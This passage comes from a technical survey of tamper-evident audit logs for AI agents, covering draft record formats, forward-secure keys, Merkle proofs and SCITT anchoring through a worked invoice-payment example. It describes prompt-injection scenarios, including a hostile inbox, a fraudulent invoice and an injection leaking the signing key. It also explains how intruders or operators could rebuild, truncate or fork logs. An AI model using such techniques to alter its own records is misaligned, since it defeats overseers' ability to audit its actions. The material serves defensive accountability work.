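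Mih includes a field for whether a person actually made the decision, and it must not be set to true when a policy approved the action automatically. A verifier can check that this field is consistent with the approver-type field, but it can't tell whether a person actually reviewed the action. The draft also contradicts itself about who can be an approver. One section allows a counterparty, while another treats anyone except a human or a policy as invalid, so two verifiers could disagree about whether the same entry is valid.

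### Inputs

An agent's input for one step may include its standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. These are often too large or too sensitive for the log. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in entries and recommends keeping each entry under 64 KB. The recorder instead logs a hash of each input and stores the input itself elsewhere.

A single hash over the whole input is enough to detect a change, but to check it an auditor needs every byte of the input in the right order, so one missing document makes the rest uncheckable. Separate hashes, each with a note of the source, let an investigator test whether a particular email or web page was in the model's input, which is useful after a suspected prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox the agent has permission to read is also a source of hostile instructions.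 Emirdag's format combines one hash of the agent's input with separate input and output hashes for each tool call.

The recorder should also hash the bytes that the model received. A harness may convert a PDF to text, drop the last pages to save space, or summarise older messages. The hash of the original PDF then identifies the file the harness opened, but not what the model received. For the invoice, the recorder can log both hashes.

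Sharif and Emirdag include optional fields for a hash of the model's written reasoning. The hash can show that the operator hasn't changed the text since the hash was recorded, but the text may not accurately explain why the model chose an action. Any of these hashes is useless if the operator has lost the payload, because no one can recover the content from the hash. Deliberate deletion and the hiding of sensitive fields need other techniques.

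### Outputs

The action a model proposes can differ from the action the harness dispatches, and neither guarantees the intended effect. For example, a model may propose a payment of 4,900 euros, a filter in the harness may correct the account format, and the bank may accept the request but reject the payment an hour later. An entry that records all three as "output" can't show where an error began.

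Mih covers the later stages in the most detail. An effect has one of five statuses: planned, dispatched, confirmed, failed or reverted. A recorder may use "confirmed" only if it includes a hash of the response it observed. Another field records whether the component that controls the action observed the effect directly or only repeated what the agent's software reported.

A dishonest recorder could still present an attempt as a completion, although Mih claims that the rule prevents a producer from doing so. The basic verifier checks that the response hash is present and correctly formed, but it doesn't have the response, so the recorder could insert the hash of anything. The rule does stop an honest recorder from carelessly logging "confirmed" when it has received no reply. To verify the effect itself, an auditor would have to compare the response with the bank's record.

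Even a real response may not show the final outcome, since "accepted" from a bank may only mean that it has queued the payment. Emirdag provides the outcome "pending confirmation" for this. If the bank later reverses the payment, Mih requires a new entry that refers to the earlier one and leaves it unchanged.

### Entries before and after an action

Emirdag asks for exactly one record per consequential action, with the action's completion time as the main timestamp. This keeps the log short, but a crash after a payment and before its record is written can leave the payment out of the log. An entry written before the call avoids that gap but can't include the result.

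Writing one entry before the action and another after it solves the problem, but requires an extra signature and disk write. For high-risk actions that need a record in advance, Sharif expects a second entry with the outcome, which should contain the identifier of the entry that authorised the action. That seems right for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. When an agent only reads a file, one entry afterwards is usually enough.

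Making two entries per action can mislead readers. In Sharif's format, "success" in an entry made before the action means that the policy check allowed it, while in an entry made afterwards it means that the action worked. A search for successful payments that ignored the timing field would include payments the bank never made and count completed ones twice. Mih's format has a different weakness, because the effect record for a planned action can't include a hash of the request and so doesn't commit the recorder to the payee and amount before the agent sends the payment.

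A hash chain alone doesn't prove that a decision preceded an action, even if the entry is marked as written beforehand, though Sharif argues that such an entry does. A recorder could write the entry after the payment and mark it as earlier. The invoice agent can give stronger evidence of the order by including h3, the hash of its policy decision, in the payment request. If the bank stores the hash, the bank's own records show that entry 3 existed before the request arrived.

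### Refused actions

A log that contains only completed actions can't show whether the controls ever stopped anything. Mih therefore requires an entry for every verdict, including blocked actions, refusals, timeouts and errors. Sharif uses the outcome "denied" and offers nine standard reasons, such as a missing permission or a match on a sanctions list. Entries for refusals must be marked as written before execution.

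Emirdag's format has no outcome for a refusal. The nearest is "failed", which would also cover a payment that failed because the bank's server was down. Sahu's entries have a single true-or-false field for success, so the reason for a refusal has to go into the free-form parameters.

Mih describes an entry for a refusal as "auditor-grade evidence" that a gate worked. The entry is good evidence that the recorder logged a refusal, but the agent might have carried out the same action another way. An investigator can search the bank's records for the payee and amount in the refused request.

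In Mih's format, when a request needs a person's decision, the entry that records the request never changes. A new entry records the decision and supersedes the original, so an auditor can list the requests that nobody has answered. If two entries record decisions on the same request, the earlier one counts and the verifier reports the later one.

### The formats compared

| Content | Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | AgentInteractionRecord (Emirdag) | Agent Action Capsule (Mih) | Agent Action Receipt (Sahu) |
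|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier and version | Identifier and version; running copy optional | Identity and version in one field | Optional name |
| Model | Optional | Part of the version | Recommended when the configuration changes | No field |
| Operator | No field | Required | Required | No field |
| User | Only if a person overrides the agent | Optional | No field | Optional name |
| Authorization | Optional mechanism and policy reference | Optional token type, scopes, service and expiry; policy references | Decision and type of approver; references to outside permits | Free-form parameters |
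| Inputs | Hashes of input and tool parameters | Hash of input; hashes for each tool call | Hash of the request | Free-form parameters |
| Result | Outcome; hash of tool response | Outcome; hash of output | Effect status; hash of response if confirmed | True or false |
| Timing | Before, during or after the action | After | At each verdict, with later updates | Once the result is known |
| Refusal | "Denied", with optional reasons | No outcome for it | Required | Success is false |
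| Another agent's records | Delegate and its session | Parent record identifier; credentials | Hashes of outside records | No field |

A short format is easier to implement correctly, and Sahu's nine-field format can hold most of the missing content in the parameters. But two companies would probably arrange that content differently, so an auditor would need separate software to read each company's entries. Emirdag's 34 fields avoid some of this problem, but many are optional and can be empty. In Sahu's format, authorization details should go inside the signed parameters, because the entry's signature doesn't cover extra fields.

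### Linking one agent's chain to another's

When one agent delegates work to another, an investigator needs to connect their logs and establish how much authority the first agent gave the second. A hash can connect the logs, as with the sub-agent in the previous section. Proving the authority also requires a signature, because anyone who sees an entry's hash can copy it into their own log and claim to have received the task.

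Suppose the invoice agent asks another company's agent to check the supplier's bank account. Combining elements of the drafts gives this procedure:

1. The invoice agent logs a delegation entry with the other agent's identifier, a hash of the task description and the limits on what it may do. The hash of this entry is d.
2. The invoice agent, or an authorization server, signs a delegation token that contains d, both agents' identifiers, the permitted actions and an expiry time.
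3. The checking agent verifies the token and puts d and the token's hash in entry 0 of its own log.
4. When it has finished, it returns the result and its head, and the invoice agent logs both.

The delegation entry can't contain the token's hash, because the token contains the entry's hash, but the invoice agent can log the token in its next entry. An auditor with both logs can then check that d matches the delegation entry, that the token's signature is valid, and that the checking agent stayed within its limits. If the checking agent delegates part of the job, the token it issues may pass on some of its permissions but must not add any.

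The drafts contain parts of this procedure. Sharif's delegation entry includes the delegate's identifier, a hash of the task and optional constraints, and refers to the child session by a random identifier. Emirdag uses a record identifier for the parent entry and references to signed credentials for the chain of authority. But an operator could rewrite the parent entry and keep its identifier, and the link would still look correct. Mih refers to other agents' records by hash, which would reveal the change.

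Mih also grades evidence from exchanges between two parties, and gives the highest grade to a result that both have signed. The basic verifier awards this grade if the right fields are present and well formed. It doesn't check the other party's signature, so the auditor has to do that separately.

No common format for such links exists yet. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing tokens, designed for one organisation and a few steps of delegation, can't adequately express or verify authority that agents repeatedly delegate across companies. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose an overall architecture, but according to Sahu it leaves the record format unspecified.

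### Entry 4 in full

Entry 4 records the payment call in the invoice example. The recorder writes it just before the harness sends the request. The names and numbers below are invented. The last column shows where an auditor could check each value.

| Field | Value in entry 4 | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Number 4; previous hash h3 | Entries 3 and 5 |
| Time and phase | 14 September 2026, 09:31:07 UTC; before dispatch | Bank's time of receipt |
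| Agent instance | invoice-agent-0381 | Entry 0; agent named in the grant |
| Model | example-model 4.2 | Model provider's usage records |
| Harness build | SHA-256 hash of the installed program | Developer's published hash |
| Operator | Example Ltd | Registered owner of the signing key |
| On behalf of | User finance-17 | User named in the grant |
| Grant | Number pay-2207 from auth.example.com; token hash in entry 2 | Authorization server's log |
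| Scope and expiry | One payment of 4,900 euros to Northside Paper, account ending 8841; until 10:00 UTC | Authorization server's log |
| Policy | Payments policy, version 12: allowed, as recorded in entry 3 | Stored policy text |
| Approval | User finance-17 at 09:30:40 UTC; hash of the approved payee, account and amount | Authorization server's log |
| Inputs | Hashes of the invoice PDF and of the text given to the model, as in entry 1 | Stored files; supplier's copy of the invoice |
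| Action proposed | Hash of the model's tool request | Stored payload |
| Request to be sent | Pay 4,900 euros to Northside Paper, account ending 8841, with h3 as reference; hash of the full request | Bank's record of the request |
| Observed effect | None yet | Entry 5; bank statement |

The harness sends the request only after the recorder has signed and stored this entry. The bank's reply goes into entry 5.

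An investigator can now look into the supplier's complaint. If the bank received a different account number from the one in entry 4, the harness sent something other than what the recorder logged. If the bank's record matches entry 4 but the authorization server's log shows another account, the agent exceeded its authority. If all three agree, the investigator can retrieve the invoice, check it against the hash in entry 1, and compare it with the supplier's own copy. If the supplier's copy shows a different account number, someone altered the invoice before the agent read it, and the person who approved the payment was deceived too.

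## What can the holder of a local chain still change?

In the supplier's dispute, comparing entry 4 with the bank's record is useful only if entry 4 is still what the recorder wrote. The agent, an intruder, or administrators at the operator, Example Ltd, may be able to write to the file. How much they can change unnoticed depends on which keys they can use and whether anyone elsewhere has kept a hash from the log.

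### Four attacks on the invoice log

Suppose someone can write to the file but has no key. If they change only the 4,900 in entry 4 to 490, the broken link at entry 5 reveals the edit.

A more patient forger also recomputes h4 to h7. If the entries are unsigned, the result is a valid chain, and only someone who has kept the old h7 can tell that it isn't the original. In the Python prototype of Bindschaedler and colleagues, encoding, hashing and chaining an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, so rebuilding 10,000 entries would take about half a second. Making the content consistent takes more care, because the grant in entry 2 is also for 4,900 euros. A careful forger would rebuild from entry 2, but still couldn't change the records of the bank and the authorization server.

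Deleting entries 4 to 7 takes even less work and no key. The remaining entries describe an agent that read an invoice, obtained a grant, passed a policy check and stopped. If the forger deletes the entries while the recorder is stopped, the recorder finds entry 3 at the end of the file when it restarts, and signs the next event as a new entry 4. The log then has no visible gap, and its new signatures are genuine even though the history before them is false.

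Forking means keeping two versions of the log. Example Ltd could show its supplier a log in which entry 4 records a payment of 4,900 euros, and show its auditor another in which the amount is 490. The two logs share entries 0 and 1, have eight entries each, and pass every check. The supplier and the auditor would notice only if they compared heads, and they may not know of each other. The company doesn't need to plan the fork, since it can build the second branch when the second reader asks for the log.

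### Who can use the signing key

Signatures stop only people without the key from rebuilding the chain. The key holder can still rebuild or fork it, but the signatures can leave evidence. If the supplier and the auditor compare their logs, they will find two different entries numbered 4, both signed with Example Ltd's key. The company could accuse one of them of inventing an entry if the logs were unsigned, but because they are signed, it has to explain how its key signed both. The true explanation might be a restored snapshot or a stolen key.

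The value of a signature depends on where the key is. If the key is in the agent's own process, or in a file that its shell commands can read, the agent can sign any entry. A prompt injection could also make the agent send the key to an outsider, who could then sign false entries on another computer.

Moving the key to the harness helps only if the harness runs the agent's commands under a separate account that can't read the key. Even then, an intruder with administrator rights can take the key. *aiAuthZ* makes a similar point about permission checks, which fail along with the process that contains them.

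A hardware security module signs data without releasing the key, so an intruder can't copy the key and can forge entries only while they have access to the machine. During that time, an ordinary module will sign whatever the machine submits, including rebuilt versions of entries 4 to 7. A module with its own counter could reject a second entry 4, which would block both rebuilding and forking under that key. An auditor who could read the counter would also notice if entries were missing from the end of the log. Even this module can't verify that the logged events took place.

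The last option is a separate service. *aiAuthZ* puts a gateway on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway checks each tool call before it runs and adds the decision to a hash chain, so a hijacked agent can't rewrite earlier decisions. But the chain's rows are hashed and not signed, so an administrator of the gateway's database could rebuild all of them. *aiAuthZ* concedes that only an external anchor would reveal the change.

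The gateway's records are also weak evidence of what users requested. Users authenticate their messages to the gateway with keyed hashes, so the gateway holds their secret keys and could have produced any of those messages itself. If user finance-17 denied requesting the payment, the records might satisfy Example Ltd, but they would not prove to an outsider that finance-17 had requested it.

### AGTP-LOG, where the platform signs

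In the formats of Sharif, Emirdag and Sahu, the signing key belongs to the agent's side. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) instead proposes that the governance platform that issues agents their identities also run the log (AGTP-LOG) and sign every statement in it, and that nobody else may submit statements. The log is for agents that use the Agent Transfer Protocol, which is itself only a proposal. Hood's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft without formal standing in the IETF. Version 02 is dated 26 May 2026 and expires on 27 November.

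Hood argues that an agent can't forge, alter or omit its own records under this design, because it doesn't have the platform's key. That is correct for the records in AGTP-LOG, but the five required event types cover only the issue, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and deprecation of an agent's identity. For the invoice agent, the log would show when the platform activated it and perhaps that the platform suspended it after the supplier complained, but not the payment. A platform may register and add other event types, but signing every tool call this way would require a network connection for each entry.

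The design also moves the risk to the platform. Hood lists what a compromised platform could do:

- create a fraudulent agent identity and log it
- refuse to log valid statements
- backdate statements
- run two parallel logs and show them to different verifiers

Witnesses who countersign the log's state would make the last of these harder, but the draft leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version. If Example Ltd ran its own governance platform, the separation would protect the log from the agent but not from the company.

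The draft also has a circular step. The log statement for a new agent must contain the agent's identifier, which is the hash of its identity document. But the platform must put the receipt for that statement into the document before computing the identifier. The identifier in the log therefore can't match the agent's final identifier, and a search of the log for the final one would not find the statement.

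### Forward-secure keys

An offline recorder has to keep a key on its own machine, where an intruder may eventually find it. Forward-secure logging limits what the intruder can do with that key. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a method that uses a new key for every entry. Simplified to the parts that protect integrity, it works like this:

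tag(i) = MAC(K(i), h(i))

K(i+1) = H(K(i))

A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed hash like those in the gateway. The recorder uses K(i) to compute a tag over the hash of entry i and stores the tag with the entry. It then hashes K(i) to get the next key and erases K(i). Anyone with K(0) can compute all the later keys and check every tag, but nobody can reverse the hash function to recover an earlier key.

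If an intruder takes over the invoice agent's machine after entry 7, the only key there is K(8). To change the amount in entry 4, the intruder would need K(4) to K(7) to compute valid tags for the new entries 4 to 7, but the recorder has erased those keys. If the recorder had used an ordinary signing key, the intruder could have signed all four entries again.

The recorder must send K(0) to a trusted machine before it starts logging. This also prevents someone from deleting the whole log and claiming it never existed, because the trusted machine has a record of it. For a recorder without a network connection, Schneier and Kelsey suggest sending the start-up messages by courier on diskettes.

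Their full method also encrypts each entry with a key derived from K(i), so the intruder can't read old entries. The hash chain covers the encrypted text, which lets a checker follow the links without being able to read the contents.

Bellare and Yee developed the underlying theory in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001, first version 1998). They called the property forward integrity, meaning that an attacker who has the current key still can't alter data from before the break-in without detection. Their log scheme changes the key periodically and ends each period with an entry that records how many entries it contains. This takes less work than changing the key for every entry, but an intruder can forge everything since the last key change. With hourly changes, an intruder who arrived at 09:50 could rewrite the log of the whole invoice payment, which began shortly after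 09:30.

These methods work only if the recorder actually erases its old keys. A recorder that has to survive a restart keeps its current key on disk, and an old key may remain in a backup or in disk space not yet overwritten. Snapshots are especially dangerous. A snapshot taken after entry 3 contains K(4), and anyone who obtains it can compute all later keys and forge every entry from entry 4 on. The operator should therefore leave the key out of snapshots. A restored recorder then has no key and must start a new chain, which is the safest course after any restoration.

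### After the takeover

Even with forward-secure keys, nothing written after a full takeover can be trusted. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal the deletion of earlier entries but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion requires write-once storage or a paper printout.

If an attacker takes over the recorder after it has written an entry but before it has replaced the key, the attacker can change that last entry too.

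The tags don't show when an intruder took control. If it happened between entries 4 and 5, the payment call is protected, but the bank's response in entry 5 may be invented, even though both have valid tags. An investigator has to date the break-in from other evidence, such as network records, before deciding which entries to rely on.

A prompt injection doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of the log. If a fraudulent invoice misleads the model but the attacker can't access the recorder or its key, the recorder can still log the harmful tool call correctly.

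Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), allow one exception to the limit, for machines whose keys a remote server or trusted hardware regularly updates. A key stolen on Monday would be useless after Tuesday's update. Such updates can protect a log once the intruder has gone, but an intruder who still controls the recorder can keep submitting false events.

### Cutting off the end

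An intruder can still truncate a log even if the key changes for each entry. If they delete entries 4 to 7, the tags on entries 0 to 3 are still valid. Ma and Tsudik consider this a realistic attack because the latest entries are the ones most likely to record the break-in, and they found the weakness in both the Schneier-Kelsey and the Bellare-Yee schemes. Closing the log properly gives some protection. The recorder writes a final entry and erases its last key, so nobody can later add a valid ending at an earlier point. The log of an agent that is still working lacks this protection because it has no final entry yet.

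Their remedy is to replace the separate tags with a single running tag, u, which covers the whole log:

u(i) = H(u(i−1) ‖ MAC(K(i), entry i))

The recorder joins the two values (‖) before hashing them. After each entry, it overwrites the old running tag, then erases the key and the individual MAC. When the intruder arrives after entry 7, the machine holds only u(7) and K(8). To pass off entries 0 to 3 as the whole log, the intruder would need u(3), which the recorder has overwritten and nobody can recompute without the erased keys. The intruder can extend the log from u(7) or destroy it, but can't produce a valid shorter version.

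A running tag reveals that entries were removed from the end of the log only if no earlier tag survives. A backup made after entry 3 contains entries 0 to 3 and the tag u(3), which together pass as a complete log. The tag shows only that the log was once in this state, so an auditor needs an entry count or a later hash from another source to know whether it is the latest state.

The single tag also saves space, but an auditor can't use it to check one entry alone. Keeping the individual MACs would allow that, but the intruder could then recompute u(3) from them. Ma and Tsudik refer to an extension that solves this problem.

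They also found a flaw in the way Schneier and Kelsey let an outside checker verify a log. The checker follows the hash chain and sends only the last hash and tag to the trusted machine, on the assumption that if the last tag is correct, everything before it is too. Suppose the intruder with K(8) changes entry 4, recomputes h4 to h7, leaves the old tags in place, and adds an entry 8 that links to the new h7 and has a valid tag. The check succeeds, even though the tags on entries 4 to 7 are now wrong. The trusted machine would discover the change if it later received the log and tested every tag, but by then the checker might have acted on the false version. A verifier for a forward-secure log should therefore check every tag from the start.

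### An operator who kept the first key

Forward security requires the machine to be trustworthy when the log begins. That is a reasonable assumption for an intruder who arrives in week three, but not for an operator, who can copy K(0) when the recorder generates it. From K(0) the operator can compute every later key, change 4,900 to 490, and recompute all the tags, including the running tag. Erasing a key leaves no proof, so the supplier cannot check that Example Ltd kept no copy.

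The same problem arises with auditors, because anyone who can check the tags with K(0) can also forge them. Ma and Tsudik therefore keep two running tags with separate keys, one for ordinary verifiers and one for a trusted server. A dishonest verifier could alter the log and fool other verifiers, but not the server.

With public-key signatures, the verifiers don't have to be trusted. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) lets people check a log without being able to write to it. According to Ma and Tsudik, the scheme remains open to truncation. Their own public-key version, which also resists truncation, took between 5.6 and 30 milliseconds per entry on a laptop of the time, depending on the signature scheme. Checking 10,000 entries took between 21 seconds and five and a half minutes. For an agent that waits seconds for each model response, a delay of 30 milliseconds per entry would hardly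 matter. But these schemes don't restrain the operator either, because whoever generates the first secret key can keep it.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest using their method on a computer whose controller might want to "rewrite history". This can work if someone else installs the first key and the controller can't extract it. Their example is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, that a bank occasionally inspects. An agent's operator could similarly use a sealed recorder supplied by its auditor, although the operator would still decide which events reach it. Few agents run on such hardware. More often, the operator installs the recorder on its own server and can read the key from the start.

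An outside anchor works even if the operator has every key, because new signatures or tags can't make a rebuilt log match the anchor. But Example Ltd could still have changed the amount at 09:34 if it lodged h7 at 09:35. The anchor exposes a fork only if both readers check their logs against it.

The table shows whether a verifier would detect each attack on the invoice log, assuming the verifier has a trusted key where one is needed and checks every signature or tag. In the last column, the verifier also has an anchor of h7 from before the attack.

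| Attack | Plain chain | Signed chain | Forward-secure chain | Chain with outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change entry 4 and leave the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild the chain without a key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild after stealing the current key | No | No | Yes, for entries before the theft | Yes |
| Rebuild as an operator with the first key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Delete entries 4 to 7 as an intruder | No | No | Only with a running tag | Yes |
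| Show two branches as the operator | Only if readers compare logs | Only if readers compare logs | Only if readers compare logs | Yes, if both readers use the same anchor |
| Write false entries after taking over the recorder | No | No | No | No |

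## How is a batch of entries anchored in a transparency service?

To anchor its invoice agent's log, Example Ltd can register one short signed statement for each batch of entries with a transparency service.

### From closed batch to receipt

Suppose the recorder closes a batch after every eight entries. The invoice payment, entries 0 to 7, is then batch 0, and the recorder anchors it as follows:

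1. Close the batch, so that any new entry goes into batch 1.
2. Build a Merkle tree over the eight entries and compute its root, M(0).
3. Combine M(0) with the chained root of the previous batch to get a new chained root, R(0).
4. Sign a statement that names the agent instance, the range of entries and the roots.
5. Send the statement to the transparency service.
6. Check the receipt that the service returns, and store it beside the log with the statement.

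The formula for step 3 comes from Bindschaedler and colleagues:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

The first batch has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes take the place of R(t−1). If the agent then writes entries 8 to 15, R(1) is the hash of M(1) and R(0), so it commits to both batches. Entry 8 already contains h7, but an auditor needs the entries to check that link. With chained roots, an auditor who has only the statements can notice that a whole batch is missing, because the next root was computed from one that no available statement contains.

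Bindschaedler and colleagues put only the chained root and a hash of its predecessor on a blockchain. A statement for a transparency service can hold more:

```
issuer          Example Ltd
subject         invoice-agent-0381
batch           0
entries         0 to 7
batch root      M(0)
previous root   32 zero bytes
chained root    R(0)
head            h7
closed at       14 September 2026, 09:34:20 UTC
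```

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), an Internet-Draft now at version 01, defines a shorter statement called a checkpoint. It contains the chain's name, the latest entry's number and hash, and a time, but no Merkle root.

The range of entries can distinguish two batches that have the same root. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the prototype of Bindschaedler and colleagues fills out the tree by repeating the last leaf. A batch of seven entries therefore has the same root as a batch of eight in which the last entry appears twice.

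The recorder can also put a hash of the receipt in its next entry. Only the service could have produced the receipt's signature, so the recorder must have written that entry, and every later one, after the service issued the receipt. The next registration then sets a latest possible time for the same entries.

### When the link is down

While the recorder has no connection to the transparency service, it keeps writing entries and closing batches. It signs a statement for each closed batch and queues the statement on disk. When the connection returns, it submits the queued statements, oldest first.

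Suppose Example Ltd loses its connection at 09:34 on Monday, 14 September, and gets it back at 14:00 on Wednesday. The receipt for batch 0 then proves that the eight entries existed by Wednesday afternoon. The statement still gives Monday as the closing time, but that time comes from the agent's machine. Until Wednesday, anyone with the keys could have rebuilt the entries, the roots and the statement.

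If 50 batches have queued up, the recorder could register only R(49), which commits to all of them. Registering each batch separately would give no better evidence of time, since all the registrations would take place within a few minutes, but it would make later checks slightly simpler. With R(49) alone, an auditor checking entry 4 would also need M(1) to M(49), which total 1,568 bytes.

The connection may also fail after the service has registered a statement but before the receipt arrives. The recorder should then resend the stored statement rather than create a new one. If two anchors from the same recorder give different roots for one batch number, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the earlier anchor and treat the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. An accidental fork from a restored snapshot can cause the same conflict.

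### Proving that entry 4 is in the batch

When the supplier disputes the payment, Example Ltd can show that entry 4 belongs to batch 0 without handing over the other seven entries. In the tree below, L4 is the hash of entry 4, and N(4–5) is the hash of L4 and L5 together.

```
                        M(0)
               /                    \
          N(0–3)                    N(4–7)
         /      \                  /      \
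     N(0–1)    N(2–3)          N(4–5)    N(6–7)
     /   \     /   \           /   \     /   \
    L0   L1   L2   L3         L4   L5   L6   L7
```

The verifier has entry 4 and needs three more hashes: leaf L5, the node N(6–7) over entries 6 and 7, and the node N(0–3) over entries 0 to 3. It then computes:

L4 = H(entry 4)

N(4–5) = H(L4 ‖ L5)

N(4–7) = H(N(4–5) ‖ N(6–7))

M(0) = H(N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7))

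The verifier compares the result with the batch root in the signed statement. If someone has changed 4,900 euros to 490, L4 and every value computed from it will be different. The verifier also needs the entry's position and the size of the batch, because these determine which hash goes on the left at each level.

A real format also needs a rule to stop someone from presenting an inner node as an entry. Certificate Transparency puts the byte 0x00 before each leaf's data and 0x01 before each pair of hashes when hashing them, so leaves and inner nodes can't be confused.

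The three hashes take up 96 bytes, and doubling the batch adds only one hash. A batch of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for a system component that records agents' actions, cites Crosby and Wallach's figure of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. The hashes alone would take 864 bytes at that size, so Crosby and Wallach's format presumably includes other data.

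An anchor that contains only the chain's head doesn't allow such short proofs. *aiAuthZ* lets operators fetch the current head and store it in a transparency log or in cloud storage that blocks overwriting. The head commits to the same entries, but to check entry 4 against h7, an auditor needs entries 5, 6 and 7 as well. To check an early entry in a long log, the auditor could need nearly the whole log.

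### Proving that the service's log has only grown

The transparency service also keeps a Merkle tree. Its leaves are the signed statements of everyone who uses the service, and its root changes with each registration. The receipt for batch 0 refers to the root at one moment. An auditor who returns a year later can use a consistency proof to check whether the service has since removed or altered anything.

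Suppose the service's log held six statements when it issued the receipt and now holds eight. Let A be the node over statements 0 to 3, B the node over 4 and 5, and C the node over 6 and 7. Under Certificate Transparency's rules, the two roots are:

old root = H(A ‖ B)

new root = H(A ‖ H(B ‖ C))

The service supplies A, B and C. The auditor computes both roots and compares the first with the root from the old receipt and the second with the root the service has now signed. If both match, the first six statements are unchanged and in the same positions. If the service had removed statement 2, it could not find three hashes that produce both roots without breaking the hash function.

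*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) specifies a format for both kinds of proof. The IETF published it as RFC 9942, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. Its example consistency proof needs six hashes to cover growth from 20 statements to 104. The verifier checks the service's signature on the new root, then the hashes. Steele and colleagues recommend that software return a single yes or no for the whole check, because reporting the two results separately might lead someone to accept a valid signature on an invalid proof.

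### The SCITT architecture

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It is RFC 9943, also a Proposed Standard from June 2026, so it has the IETF's approval, which the proposals for agent logs lack. Its examples, such as component lists and vulnerability scans, come from software supply chains, but its message formats work for other subjects.

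| Term | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Party that signs a statement | Example Ltd |
| Signed statement | Any data, with the issuer's signature and a header that names the issuer and the subject | Statement for batch 0 |
| Registration policy | Conditions that a statement must meet before registration | Accept batches from enrolled agents |
| Transparency service | Party that keeps the append-only log | An outside company |
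| Receipt | The service's signed proof that the statement is in its log | Proof for batch 0 |
| Relying party | Anyone who checks the statement and uses it | The supplier or an auditor |

A signed statement uses COSE, a standard way to sign data in the CBOR format. The signed part of the header must name the issuer and subject and identify the signing key. The service doesn't have to interpret the payload, which can be encrypted or just a hash.

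Registration begins when a client logs in to the service and submits a statement. The service verifies the signature, checks that the header is complete and applies its registration policy. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and then issues a receipt. It can register several statements together and send the receipts later, but it must never release a receipt before registration. The client doesn't have to be the issuer, so if an agent never goes online, an engineer could carry its signed statements to another computer on a memory stick, submit them there and bring back the receipts. The IETF's draft *SCRAPI* (2026) describes the interface for submissions over HTTP but doesn't cover other transports.

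Every service must check signatures against a list of keys or authorities it trusts. Its policy can add any other conditions, or none. The service must register the policy and the list in its own log, apply the latest registered version, and keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks. An auditor should read the policy that applied when the batch was registered, because a receipt from a service that accepts every authenticated submission shows much less than one from a service with strict rules. A policy can also depend on what the log already contains. For example, a service could refuse batch 2 from invoice-agent-0381 until it has registered batch 1, and require the previous root in the new statement to match batch 1's root.

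The log must prevent anyone from changing, deleting or reordering its statements, show the same sequence to everyone with access, and let authorised readers replay that sequence to check that the service registered each statement correctly. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional, so an operator who wants them should ask before choosing a service.

In the receipts that Steele and colleagues define, the service signs the root of its tree but normally leaves the root out of the message. The verifier has to compute the root from the statement and the inclusion proof, then check the signature against the result. This prevents software from checking the signature on a root without checking that the statement is in that root's tree.

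A receipt doesn't necessarily include the registration time. Birkholz and colleagues define this as the moment the service added the statement to its log, but the fields they require in a receipt don't include a time, and neither does their example receipt. A service can also issue a new receipt for an old statement. An operator who wants to prove that a batch existed by a certain date therefore needs a service that includes the registration time in what it signs.

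Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves that the issuer produced a statement, which may still be false. They add that issuers can submit some statements and hold back others, and that relying parties can't assume the log follows the order of signing unless the policy says so. Chained roots solve the ordering problem for batches from one agent.

### An independent custodian for every record

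Emirdag's draft applies SCITT to agents by registering each record separately. The operator is the issuer. An "Evidence Custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent runs the transparency service and holds the signed records. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted, according to its status page, and it expires on 15 October 2026.

The custodian's registration policy includes many of the same checks as the verifier described earlier. The custodian rejects records that don't link to the last one it admitted, and it also checks the signature, the required fields and the sequence number. It would therefore detect a missing entry if entry 6 arrived straight after entry 4. It would not detect an action that never reached the recorder, because that would leave no gap in the sequence numbers.

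The design is unsuitable for agents that work offline because the custodian must reject any record that the operator captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it, and the policy has no exception for outages. If Example Ltd lost its connection from Monday to Wednesday, the custodian would refuse Monday's records. It would also have to refuse all later ones, since they link back to records it never admitted. The company would have to start a new chain under another agent identifier or falsify the capture times. The rule limits how long an operator can work on a false record before submitting it, but only if the operator reports the capture time truthfully.

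The custodian's receipt contains the record's identifier, chain hash and sequence number, the time of admission and the name of the service. It doesn't use a Merkle tree, but Emirdag argues that the chain hash gives "the same structural guarantee as a Merkle tree inclusion proof". The chain hash does tie the record to one position in the chain, but checking it can take much more data. To connect an old receipt to one issued a million records later, a verifier needs the content hash and timestamp of every record in between, about 40 MB. The draft also predates RFC 9942 and leaves alignment with that RFC's receipt format to a later version, so standard software can't yet read these receipts.

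### Registering a separate statement

Mih separates the agent's signature from the registration. An Agent Action Capsule's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its content in canonical form. The agent's side signs this 32-byte hash in an envelope whose header has only three fields. The envelope is not a valid SCITT statement because it doesn't name an issuer or a subject, and a service must not register it as one.

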